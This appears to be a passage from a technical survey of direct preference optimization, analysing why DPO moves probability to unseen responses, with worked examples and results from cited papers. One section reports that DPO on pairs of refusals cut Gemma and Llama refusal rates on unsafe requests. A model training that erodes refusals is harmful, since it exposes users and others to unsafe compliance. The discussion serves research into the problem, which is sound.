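If each response had its own free logit, DPO would barely change a model's long responses. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses each have a reference probability of 10^(−30), and β = 0.1. Reducing the loss to 0.01 takes a margin of 46, which makes the chosen response about 10^10 times as likely and the rejected one about 10^10 times less likely. The chosen response still has a probability of only about 10^(−20), and the probabilities of all the unseen responses barely change. Any larger effect on long responses must come from parameters that responses share.

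### What shared parameters can determine

Let g_y be the gradient of log π(y|x) with respect to the model's parameters. A gradient step of size η on one labelled pair changes the log-probability of any response u by approximately

η β σ(−β · margin) · g_u · (g_w − g_l),

where g_w and g_l belong to the chosen and rejected responses. The margin itself changes by the same positive factor times the squared length of g_w − g_l, so a small enough step increases it. An unseen response can go either way, depending on how its gradient overlaps with the difference between the other two.

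Sharing can also reduce the number of minimizers, as it did when A, B and C shared a single feature. Suppose each response y has a list of features φ(y), and its log-ratio is θ · φ(y) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The margin of a labelled pair is then θ · δ, where δ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. If φ(u) − φ(y) is a weighted sum of the observed differences δ for an unseen response u and a seen response y, then the log-ratio of u minus that of y is the same weighted sum of the margins. Fixing the margins therefore also fixes the odds of u over y.

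If φ(u) − φ(y) is not in the span of the observed differences, some vector v is perpendicular to all of them but not to φ(u) − φ(y). Adding a multiple of v to θ then changes the odds of u over y without changing any observed margin. So, assuming the loss has a finite minimum, the data determine the odds of an unseen response relative to a seen one exactly when their feature difference lies in that span. If every response has its own feature, this is the earlier condition that the two responses belong to the same component.

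Example 6.1 in *The Importance of Online Data*, by Song, Swamy and colleagues, illustrates the benefit. It has three responses with features [1, 0], [½, ½] and [0, 1], a uniform reference policy, and labels that compare only the first two responses. The features change by [−½, ½] from the first response to the second and again from the second to the third, so the labels also determine the third response's odds.

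The paper concludes that DPO will lower the probabilities of both seen responses and raise that of the unseen one. But the reward weights it prints, [10, 1], give rewards of 10, 5.5 and 1. At β = 1 the optimal policy is then about (0.989, 0.011, 0.0001), which favours the first response rather than the unseen one. The conclusion holds with the weights [1, 10], which give rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10 and a policy that puts 98.9% of its probability on the unseen response. Both seen responses then lose probability, which is desirable here because the unseen response is the best one.

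Song and colleagues describe this data as having global coverage, meaning that the features of the seen responses span the whole feature space. Learning from preference labels requires more than that, because the labels only give information about differences between responses. If the third response had features [1, 1] instead, the seen features would still span the space, but adding t to both weights would raise the first two log-ratios by t and the third by 2t. The margin between the first two would not change, and the third response could have any probability.

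Their simulation easily meets the stricter condition. It has 100 responses with 16 features each, and 10,000 labels on pairs among the first 50. The best response is not in any labeled pair. With both DPO and online reinforcement learning, the average log-probability of preferred responses fell during training while the log-probability of the best response rose.

A second simulation removed the features, leaving 500 separate responses, of which the labels covered 250. Song and colleagues report that the average probability of the uncovered responses rose under DPO. Gradient descent on free logits from a uniform start should instead lower it. The sum of the covered logits stays constant, and for a given sum, the sum of their exponentials is smallest when the logits are equal, as they are at the start. The total probability of the covered responses therefore cannot fall below its starting value.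 With true rewards spread evenly between −10 and 10 and β = 1, the uncovered responses would end with roughly 0.1% of the probability, down from 50%.

The discrepancy may come from the paper's formula for the policy, which divides w · φ(y) by a sum of such terms and has no exponential. Without the exponential, gradient descent preserves the sum of squared weights, and the total weight of the covered responses can only fall. With three responses, a uniform start and labels split three to one between the first two, the probability of the unseen response would rise from 0.33 to 0.36. With the exponential, it would fall to 0.30. However, the printed formula can give negative probabilities, so it may be a misprint, and the discrepancy remains unresolved.

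Language models have far more parameters than the 16-feature case. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 154,561 pairs used for LLM-jp-4 has about 50,000 parameters per pair. Near the reference policy, log-ratios are roughly linear in the parameters, so at most 154,561 independent directions of parameter change affect the margins, and billions of others do not. Gradient descent moves the parameters only along the gradient differences of labelled pairs, so it makes no changes in those other directions. How much an unseen response's log-ratio changes depends on how similar the response is, within the network, to the responses in the labelled pairs.

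### Why the chosen response can lose probability

For the chosen response, the one-step formula has the factor g_w · (g_w − g_l), which is negative when g_w · g_l exceeds the squared length of g_w. Both responses then become less probable while the margin between them grows. This fall in the probability of the chosen response is called likelihood displacement.

Fisch and colleagues analyse this question in a bag-of-words model, which draws each word of a response independently from one list of word probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary is "very", "good" and "bad", all equally likely at the start, and the only training example has "very good" as the preferred response and "very bad" as the rejected one. The word "very" occurs once in each response, so its logit cancels out of the margin and does not change during training. Gradient descent raises the logit of "good" and lowers that of "bad"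 by equal amounts.

At β = 1, the probability of "very good" rises from 0.11 to 0.16, then falls to 0.08 by the time the loss reaches 0.01. At that point, the unseen response "good good" has a probability of 0.81. In the limit, the model always writes "good good". More generally, Fisch and colleagues show that probability moves to sequences that only repeat the word with the largest difference in counts between the chosen and rejected responses.

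Their Proposition 2 proves only that an upper bound on the chosen response's probability never rises during training, which is compatible with the initial increase in this example. The example also shows that the bag-of-words model doesn't force the degenerate outcome. Raising the logit of "very" along with that of "good" leaves the margin unchanged and gives "very good" a probability of 0.25 in the limit. Gradient descent doesn't reach that policy because the loss has no gradient with respect to the logit of "very". With one free logit per response, training on a single label would have driven the chosen response's probability towards one.

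Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, study the same fall in language models. A language model computes a hidden vector from the text so far, and the logit of each possible next token is the product of that vector with the token's own vector, its unembedding. For a label between two single tokens, their Theorem 2 says that any other token z gains log-probability in proportion to

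W_z · (W_w − W_l), up to a term that is the same for every z,

where W stands for the unembeddings. The tokens that gain most are those that point in the direction from the rejected token to the chosen one, and they need not resemble the chosen token.

Suppose a model represents only one feature, the strength of a negation, with values of 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". If judges prefer "No" to "Never" three times in four, the model has to shift towards weaker negation. The odds of "No" over "Never" triple, and the odds of "Yes" over "No" grow ninefold because the difference in the feature is twice as large. Starting from 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", the policy becomes about 0.48, 0.01 and 0.51. The single feature completely determines the probability of "Yes" through the same kind of extrapolation that found the best response in the example of Song and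 colleagues, but here the extrapolation is wrong.

Razin and colleagues produced shifts of this kind in experiments. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, briefly fine-tuned each model on the preferred one-word answers, and then ran DPO on one prompt and one pair of tokens at a time. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

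| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Among the tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The displacement in the last row is harmless because another spelling of "yes" is an equally good answer. IPO gave similar results. Displacement occurred even with one prompt and one token per answer, so neither conflicts between training examples nor the length of answers can be the root cause.

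For longer responses, the theory also involves the hidden vectors at every position. Razin and colleagues condense it into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

CHES = H_w · H_l − |H_w|²,

where H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. It has the same form as the condition on gradients above, and a high score predicts a fall in the chosen response's probability. The derivation treats the hidden vectors as parameters that training can set freely and replaces a set of varying coefficients by one, so the score needed an empirical test.

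For that test, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset by CHES and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Chosen responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the losses. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. The hidden vectors of different responses mostly point in similar directions, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to H_w · H_l.

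In the most serious case, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two answers per request from each model and labelled refusals as better. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so most labels ranked one refusal above another. DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out requests. The loss went down as intended, but training moved probability from both refusals in these pairs to answers that complied.

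Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop, as did keeping up to 15%. This supports the similarity explanation, although removing so many pairs also changes the amount of data and the mix of labels. Training only on pairs where both answers were refusals lowered the refusal rate, as expected, but so did training only on pairs where neither was.

### The squeezing effect

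*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) traces the loss of probability to the part of the gradient that pushes the rejected response down. Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and a training step is taken only to reduce the probability of the last. The logit of each other token rises in proportion to that token's current probability. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002. The first token gains 0.08, about ten times what the rejected token lost, and the two tokens in between lose probability even though they were not rejected. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected token is already unlikely and the model is already confident about another.

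In the calculation with free logits, C's logit did not change because the push on the chosen response offset the push on the rejected one. When both tokens follow exactly the same text, the upward push on the chosen token lowers the logit of every other token by exactly as much as the downward push on the rejected token raises it. Once the two responses diverge, their next tokens follow different texts, and the two effects no longer cancel exactly. Squeezing therefore cannot explain the one-token results of Razin and colleagues, where the unembeddings cause the displacement, but it can add to displacement in longer answers.

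Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, none of the responses they tracked became more probable, including rephrased versions of the chosen answers. To find where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probabilities of the model's most probable next token at each position in a chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data). It measures how strongly the model concentrates probability on its top tokens after text from the dataset, so it is only indirect evidence about which whole responses became more probable.

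If unlikely rejected responses cause the squeezing, making them more likely before DPO should weaken it. Ren and Sutherland therefore first fine-tuned a model on both the chosen and the rejected responses. Other responses then lost probability more slowly during DPO. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of a model with ordinary fine-tuning 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. Before DPO, both judges had slightly preferred the model with ordinary fine-tuning. The two DPO runs used the same data and loss and differed only in their starting point.

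Two later papers offer more detailed explanations of squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes it to pairs whose rejected response is an "easy negative", which the model already separates from the chosen response. DPO reduces the gradient on such pairs, but often not enough to prevent squeezing. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. It proposes changing the optimizer while keeping the loss, which further suggests that the loss alone does not determine which policy training reaches.

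### What convergence theorems guarantee

Many proofs that DPO training converges concern only the loss, not which policy training reaches. Nika and colleagues analyse gradient descent for log-linear policies whose parameters must stay within a fixed distance of zero. Under an assumption on the data, they show that half the squared length of the gradient is at least a constant times the excess loss, so the gradient cannot vanish before the loss reaches its minimum. This inequality can also hold when the loss has a flat region of minimizers, so the result is compatible with any number of them.

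*The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate* (NeurIPS 2025) proves the stronger result that the learned reward differences converge to the true ones. It assumes that the true rewards are linear in features of the prompt and response, and that the model can represent them. The error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The guaranteed factor depends on how evenly the prompts' embeddings spread over their space, the largest number of comparisons that involve any one response, and the algebraic connectivity of the comparison graph.

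Algebraic connectivity is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian. It is zero if the graph has more than one component and small if only a few links hold the graph together. For example, 99 pairs can link 100 equally good responses, each with its own free logit, either in a chain or in a star, where every pair includes the same central response. Both graphs determine the policy uniquely. But the largest eigenvalue is about 4,000 times the second-smallest in the chain, compared with 100 times in the star. Gradient descent therefore needs roughly 40 times as many steps for the chain.

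Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, also prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step when gradients are exact and pairs are drawn uniformly from all responses, which makes the comparison graph connected. On the sparse graphs of real datasets, gradient descent can still converge, but the policy it reaches depends partly on the initial policy.

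### Too few parameters

Shared parameters can also cause the opposite problem, leaving the model unable to represent any policy that fits the true preferences. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee analyse this case in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. According to their Proposition 1, if DPO has unlimited labels that follow Bradley–Terry, it picks the implicit reward whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, among the rewards the model can represent. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often judges compared it. If the model cannot represent the true reward, these weights affect which reward DPO picks.

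Gopalan and colleagues' example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference policy, and a model with a single parameter θ. The responses' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first response's probability always lowers the second's. A positive θ best fits comparisons of responses 1 and 3, because response 1 is better. A negative θ best fits the other comparisons. They work with large β, but the table gives exact results for β = 1.

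| Comparisons in the data | θ | Policy | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 2.00 |
| Only 1 with 3 | 1.00 | (0.67, 0.09, 0.24) | 1.85 |
| Only 1 with 2 | −0.50 | (0.19, 0.51, 0.31) | 2.20 |
| Only 2 with 3 | −2.00 | (0.02, 0.87, 0.12) | 2.75 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.43 | (0.21, 0.48, 0.31) | 2.17 |

Each dataset determines a unique θ, even if it compares only one pair of responses. But that θ depends on how often each pair is compared, even though every label follows the same true rewards. If more than about 65% of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, and the rest are divided equally, the policy prefers response 1 to the better response 2. In the extreme case, its average reward falls below that of the untrained reference policy. RLHF with an accurate reward model would settle near θ = −1 whatever the mix of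 comparisons, because its reward model isn't restricted in the way the policy is.

Gopalan and colleagues note that the reference policy in this example gives each response a probability of one third, so it satisfies the global coverage condition that Song and colleagues use. But Song and colleagues' guarantee also assumes an accurate implicit reward, which the one-parameter model cannot provide.

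Both problems can occur at once in a large language model, because it usually has far more parameters than there are labelled pairs but far fewer than there are possible responses.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each labelled response. A penalty steers these numbers towards combinations that would not change the policy RLHF reaches, at least for small departures from the reference policy. The numbers can then account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. In one experiment, Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

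It is less clear how much of that gain comes from correcting the misspecification. AuxDPO adds 2n extra numbers for n labelled pairs, and the exact constraint requires that the gradients of the 2n labelled responses, weighted by these numbers, sum to zero. In a model with far more than 2n parameters, those gradients will usually be linearly independent, so the extra numbers would all have to be zero and AuxDPO would be the same as DPO. But the penalty enforces the constraint only approximately, so the extra numbers can still help fit the labels, which reduces the pressure on the policy to fit them.

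## Do language models trained with DPO move probability to unseen responses?

In a literal sense, nearly all of a language model's probability is on unseen responses both before and after DPO. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports log-probabilities for GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, during training on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments about chatbot replies. The chosen responses had an average log-probability of −247 after one pass through the data, or a probability of about 10^(−107), and −308 after 1,000 passes, or about 10^(−134). The rejected responses fell further, from −259 to −437. For a typical prompt, training therefore moved only about 10^(−107) of the probability from the pair to unseen responses, far too little to change what the model writes.

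A fall in the probability of a labelled response matters only as a sign of what happened to the many similar responses whose probabilities depend on the same parameters. It is more useful to know whether the unseen responses that gained probability were other good answers or text that a judge would reject, but few experiments measure this. In most, researchers track the labelled responses and infer the rest, and in some they observe only that the model's output got better or worse.

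### Where the probability can go

The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, so if the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, the other responses must together gain exactly what those two lost. We can't tell from this which responses gain, and they may be good ones.

Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 60% of the time, spread evenly over a million wordings, one of which is the chosen response. That response has probability 6 × 10^(−7). Training then raises the share of correct answers to 90% but makes the model terser, so that 99% of its correct answers use wordings outside the original million and the other 1% are spread evenly over the original wordings. The chosen response's probability falls to 9 × 10^(−9), a factor of about 67, although the model has become more accurate. Razin and colleagues found a small example of this harmless displacement,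 in which probability moved from "yes" to other spellings of "yes".

A shift of probability to unseen responses is less likely to be harmless when few answers are right. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics and reasoning, where several earlier studies found that DPO tends to lower performance.

The loss allows very large shifts. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, compare the RLHF objective, which penalizes departures from the reference on every response, with a version that penalizes them only on responses in the dataset. They prove that both objectives lead to the same DPO loss. Let r_u be the highest reward of any unseen response, and suppose no seen response has a higher one. The optimal policy for the narrower objective then gives each seen response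 y a log-ratio of

(r_y − r_u)/β − 1.

The log-ratios of two seen responses differ by their reward difference divided by β, as in ordinary RLHF. But because r_y is at most r_u, the probability of every seen response falls to at most 1/e of its reference value, a drop of at least 63%.

In the A–B–C example, with β = 1 and rewards of ln 3 for A, 0 for B, and ln 3 for the unseen C, this optimum is about (0.15, 0.05, 0.80). A is still three times as likely as B, so the DPO loss is at its minimum of 0.562. This result does not imply that training will lower the probability of the chosen response, because the same loss is also consistent with the full objective.

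### Inferences from falling likelihoods

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, claim explicitly that DPO moves probability to out-of-distribution responses, meaning responses unlike those in the data. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback, about 640 pairs, for 100 epochs. Throughout training they tracked

log[ π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x) ].

This quantity fell steadily under DPO, and they concluded that the probability of other responses had risen.

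The conclusion is correct, but we can learn little from it about what the model writes. The sum of two probabilities lies between the larger one and twice the larger one, so its logarithm exceeds the larger log-probability by at most 0.69. Since the rejected response's probability fell faster, the measure mostly reflects the fall in the chosen response's probability. Cho and colleagues add that similar responses probably lost probability too. This is the important step, but they infer it rather than measure it.

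In the paper's sample outputs, the DPO model repeated the same equation over and over when asked to solve X² + 3 = 12. The paper reports that its KL divergence from the reference was 372, which is very large. A second model, trained with an added term that rewards the chosen response's log-probability, produced a long run of meaningless fractions and had a KL divergence of 347. Training had pushed the probabilities of the chosen responses in its training data towards 100%, so a model can produce broken output even when the likelihoods of chosen responses don't fall.

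Both models had trained for 100 epochs on the same few hundred pairs, at a learning rate 50 to 100 times that of the paper's main experiments. With the full dataset, at most three epochs and ordinary learning rates, DPO raised the same model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 23.0 to 25.3.

A response's probability can also fall during training without ending below its starting point. *ACPO* (2026) describes DPO as suppressing likelihoods overall in a model that handles images and text. The implicit reward of the chosen responses rose at first, then declined to about +2, while the implicit reward of the rejected responses fell to about −25. But a positive implicit reward means that the chosen responses were still more probable than under the reference policy.

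Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue in *3D-Properties* that as the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, that probability disperses at random over unseen responses. They tested DPO on mathematics with Baichuan2 models of 13 and 33 billion parameters. For each problem, the 33-billion-parameter model generated eight solutions, and GPT-4 picked the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. Yan and colleagues then replaced the chosen solutions with the dataset's own, the rejected solutions with those of a weaker Qwen model, or both. GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers from 1 to 5.

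The table shows results for the smaller model, which gave top-scoring answers 32.2% of the time before DPO. The log-probabilities are per-token averages before and after training.

| Source of chosen / rejected responses | Chosen | Rejected | Top-scoring answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 / Baichuan2 | −0.918 to −0.968 | −0.939 to −0.998 | 37.1% |
| Dataset / Baichuan2 | −1.678 to −1.627 | −0.924 to −1.229 | 32.9% |
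| Baichuan2 / Qwen | −0.946 to −0.879 | −1.711 to −1.885 | 28.3% |
| Dataset / Qwen | −1.747 to −1.662 | −1.711 to −1.827 | 26.8% |

The first setup gave the best results and was the only one in which both labelled responses lost probability. The larger model showed the same pattern, with 47.5% top-scoring answers in the first setup against 44.5% before training. A fall of 0.05 in log-probability per token makes a 200-token chosen response about 22,000 times less likely, yet the smaller model solved more problems than before. At least some of the probability must have gone to better solutions. In the last two setups, the chosen responses became more probable and the smaller model got worse.

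Yan and colleagues attribute the first setup's success to the slow decline in the probability of its rejected responses, which matches the table. But these figures don't support random dispersal. Yan and colleagues measured the total probability of unseen responses only in a toy model, as did Rafailov, Xu, Cho and their respective colleagues.

### A closer look at other responses

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M on 5,000 HH-RLHF pairs and measured how log-probabilities changed relative to the reference, including those of responses outside the labelled pair. Average log-probability fell by 11.9 for chosen responses, 26.4 for rejected responses and 27.6 for unrelated responses. It rose by 5.85 for the outputs that were already most likely under the model.

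This pattern matches the squeezing effect and contradicts the idea that DPO scatters probability over arbitrary text. It is also the most direct evidence here about where probability goes in a language model. However, the figures cover only selected responses, so they do not give the total probability of any kind of answer. They also do not show whether the model's most probable outputs were good.

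### Quality at different distances from the reference

In their 2024 study of overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues evaluated the text that models generated. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses with seven values of β for each size. They used GPT-4 to estimate how often the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset, and recorded the KL divergence from the reference policy.

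For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL up to a point and then fell. The 6.9-billion-parameter runs with the loosest constraint did best after about a quarter of an epoch, then got worse as their KL kept growing. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference, and its win rate fell almost at once. IPO ended at lower KL values for the same β, and its win rate was less prone to fall.

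The win rate distinguishes a good new summary from nonsense, which the KL divergence does not. Together, they show that moderate departures gave better summaries and large ones gave worse. They do not measure how much probability went to each kind of unseen response.

The same shape appears in RLHF. For models trained against a separate reward model, Leo Gao and colleagues had earlier described quality by the formula

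R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence,

and a and b are fitted constants. Quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Rafailov and colleagues found that the formula also fits their win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, although a quadratic in d did about as well. The decline is therefore not specific to DPO, which is consistent with RLHF having the same freedom in its reward model.

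Neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward (how often it ranks the chosen response above the rejected one) predicted win rates well. DPO and SLiC showed little or no correlation. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures; the correlation disappeared among models of the same size. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a more extreme result by Pollanen, who varied β for a Llama model and found a correlation of −0.91 between the margin and reasoning ability on logic tasks.

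Xu and colleagues examined the mismatch between a model's own responses and the preference data. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 comparisons with labels for both helpfulness and safety. For training, they marked the more helpful answer as preferred when both were safe, and the safer answer otherwise. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, an unrelated set of instructions, and then trained it in several ways. In the table, each of the two filtering steps is applied in addition to those in the row above, and helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, the official model for this dataset.

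| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on the model's own answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |

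Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the safety rate by 16.4 points. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a smaller mismatch between the model and the data, but the fine-tuning also taught the model safe answers directly. Training on the model's own answers, labeled by a reward model, removed nearly all unsafe output but did not make the model helpful. These experiments measure only output quality, so any explanation of where DPO moved probability is a hypothesis.

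The most striking failure they found was in programming. They trained a CodeLlama model with 34 billion parameters on correct and incorrect solutions to competition problems from CodeContests. Before DPO, the model solved 15.2% of the test problems when ten submissions per problem were chosen from 1,000 attempts. After one epoch of DPO it solved none, and many of its outputs were meaningless code. DPO on the model's own attempts reached only 3.2%, while PPO raised the original rate to 22.4%. The first DPO result is strong evidence that probability can move to bad unseen responses in a large model, but it doesn't show why.

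### Why chosen responses should lose some probability

Rafailov and colleagues argue that a fall in the probability of chosen responses is often a normal part of learning. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses before DPO. If those responses then resemble samples from the reference, their average log-ratio is approximately

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π).

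The right-hand side is minus the forward KL, so any change to the policy, good or bad, makes this average negative.

In the A–B–C example, the average is −0.12 for the sensible policy (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and −2.20 for (0.03, 0.01, 0.96). Some fall was inevitable in both cases, but the second fall is much larger.

To test whether lowering the probability of chosen responses hurts performance, Rafailov and colleagues compared win rates with the average implicit reward of chosen responses on held-out data. Win rates improved at first as this probability fell, and declined only after it passed a threshold. The researchers conclude that some fall is necessary for improvement under the standard procedure.

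The argument depends on chosen responses being typical of the reference. It does not apply to the dataset solutions in the experiment of Yan and colleagues, which were much less likely under the model than its own solutions. Even when both responses in a pair are independent samples from the reference, the better one is not a typical sample. The average log-ratio over both responses is then −KL(π_ref ‖ π), and the chosen response's average exceeds the rejected one's by the mean margin M. On new pairs, the chosen response's average is therefore

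M/2 − KL(π_ref ‖ π).

Chosen responses gain probability on average if half the mean margin exceeds the forward KL, and lose it otherwise. If their average probability falls, the policy has therefore changed a lot relative to the preference it has learned, but its answers are not necessarily worse.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, go further and treat displacement as part of what makes DPO work for open-ended tasks. They divide each response's new probability by its reference probability and rescale the ratios so that they sum to one:

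q(y) = [ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] / Σ_y′ [ π(y′)/π_ref(y′) ].

They call q the Differential Information Distribution and measure its entropy, which is higher when q spreads over more responses. In their account, training on preferences that reflect many qualities, such as style and helpfulness, produces a high-entropy q and a smoother policy. Probability moves away from the reference policy's most likely responses, which often include the chosen ones, and spreads over many alternatives. Questions with a definite answer instead call for a low-entropy q and a more concentrated policy.

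Won and colleagues estimated the entropy of q for Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback at 464 to 696 nats (units of the natural logarithm), depending on β, compared with 375 for the reference policy. Chosen responses lost probability during DPO, as the account predicts. They then compared ordinary DPO with DPO-PG, a variant that adjusts each gradient step to raise the probability of the chosen response without raising that of the rejected one. They used two versions of the Magpie instruction data and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests.

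| Training data | DPO win rate, over four values of β | DPO-PG win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Pro | 18.5% to 23.4% | 19.6% |
| Magpie-G27 | 25.4% to 30.0% | 24.0% |

DPO also scored higher on WildBench, another test of open-ended requests, for every β, but DPO-PG did better on eight question-answering benchmarks. Results with Gemma-2-9B were similar. This pattern fits the earlier point about paraphrases, since open-ended requests have many more good answers than factual questions do.

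The entropy explanation is weaker than the task results. A concentrated policy can also produce a high-entropy q. If the reference is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and training sharpens it to (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), then q is about (0.47, 0.33, 0.20), whose entropy is 1.04, compared with 0.90 for the reference. If training doesn't change the policy, q has the highest possible entropy, because all the ratios are equal. Among the DPO runs on Magpie-G27, the one with the highest entropy had the lowest Arena-Hard win rate.

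The smoothing account also conflicts with the squeezing effect. Both start from a fall in the likelihood of chosen responses, which alone is not enough to establish where the probability went. Won and colleagues infer that it spread out, while Mouiche and Bahi found that it concentrated on the model's top outputs. The studies used different models and data, so both could be right about their own runs.

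### Other explanations for worse output

Ordinary overfitting could explain the outputs of models trained for 100 epochs on a few hundred pairs. It is a less obvious explanation for the summarization runs that declined after a quarter of an epoch, because those models had not yet trained on any pair twice. Overfitting is still possible in those runs, though, since a model can learn a pattern that occurs by chance in pairs it has trained on only once.

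Length is one such regularity. On held-out prompts, Rafailov and colleagues regressed the log-ratios of the models' own summaries on their lengths. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in runs that stayed closer to the reference. Quality still rose and then fell when they used a version of DPO that corrects for length, so length bias is not the whole cause. Length bias also overlaps with the freedom in the loss, because a model that learns to favour longer responses can move probability to responses longer than any the judges compared.

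Safety rose when Xu and colleagues removed pairs they describe as noisy or controversial from SafeRLHF. Label noise could explain the rise, since noisy labels can produce a bad policy even when the data determine it uniquely. The rise is also consistent with the displacement that Razin and colleagues found when both responses in a pair were refusals, because the filter removed pairs whose answers had the same safety label. Removing those pairs also changed the amount of data and the balance between safety and helpfulness.

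The weak relation between loss and win rate does not establish non-identifiability either, because it would also appear with a unique minimizer if the labels were poor or if GPT-4's standards differed from those of the original judges. Losses are also harder to compare across values of β, since β multiplies the margin inside the loss.

A direct test would compare policies that fit the same pairs equally well. Mouiche and Bahi's runs on Pythia-410M come close. The table gives average changes in log-probability from the reference model. Their method, Gate-DPO, weakens the push against a rejected response once that response is unlikely.

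| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning on both responses | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The IPO and Gate-DPO runs reached the same average margin, but unrelated responses lost over five times as much log-probability under IPO. DPO after extra fine-tuning reached nearly the same margin, while its chosen responses became about 200,000 times less likely. Equal averages don't guarantee equal margins on every pair, so these policies may still differ in loss. But the runs show that real language models with similar average margins can assign very different probabilities to both chosen and unrelated responses.

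## What added data or terms settle the probability of unseen responses?

To control the probabilities of unseen responses, a developer has to supplement the loss on labelled pairs with either a term that depends on more than the margins or comparisons that link components.

In the A–B–C example, every policy (0.75m, 0.25m, 1 − m) has the minimal DPO loss of 0.562. If a developer adds a second term to the loss, with a weight so small that the odds of A over B stay at 3, the term only affects which of these policies minimizes the total loss.

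| Tie-breaker | m | Policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL from the reference | 0.80 | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) |
| Reverse KL from the reference | 0.78 | (0.58, 0.19, 0.22) |
| Log-likelihood of chosen responses | 1 | Limit (0.75, 0.25, 0) |
| Invented ties of A and B with C | 0.82 | (0.62, 0.21, 0.18) |
| Sum of π(A) and π(B) stays fixed | 0.80 | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) |
| Product of π(A) and π(B) stays fixed | 0.92 | (0.69, 0.23, 0.08) |

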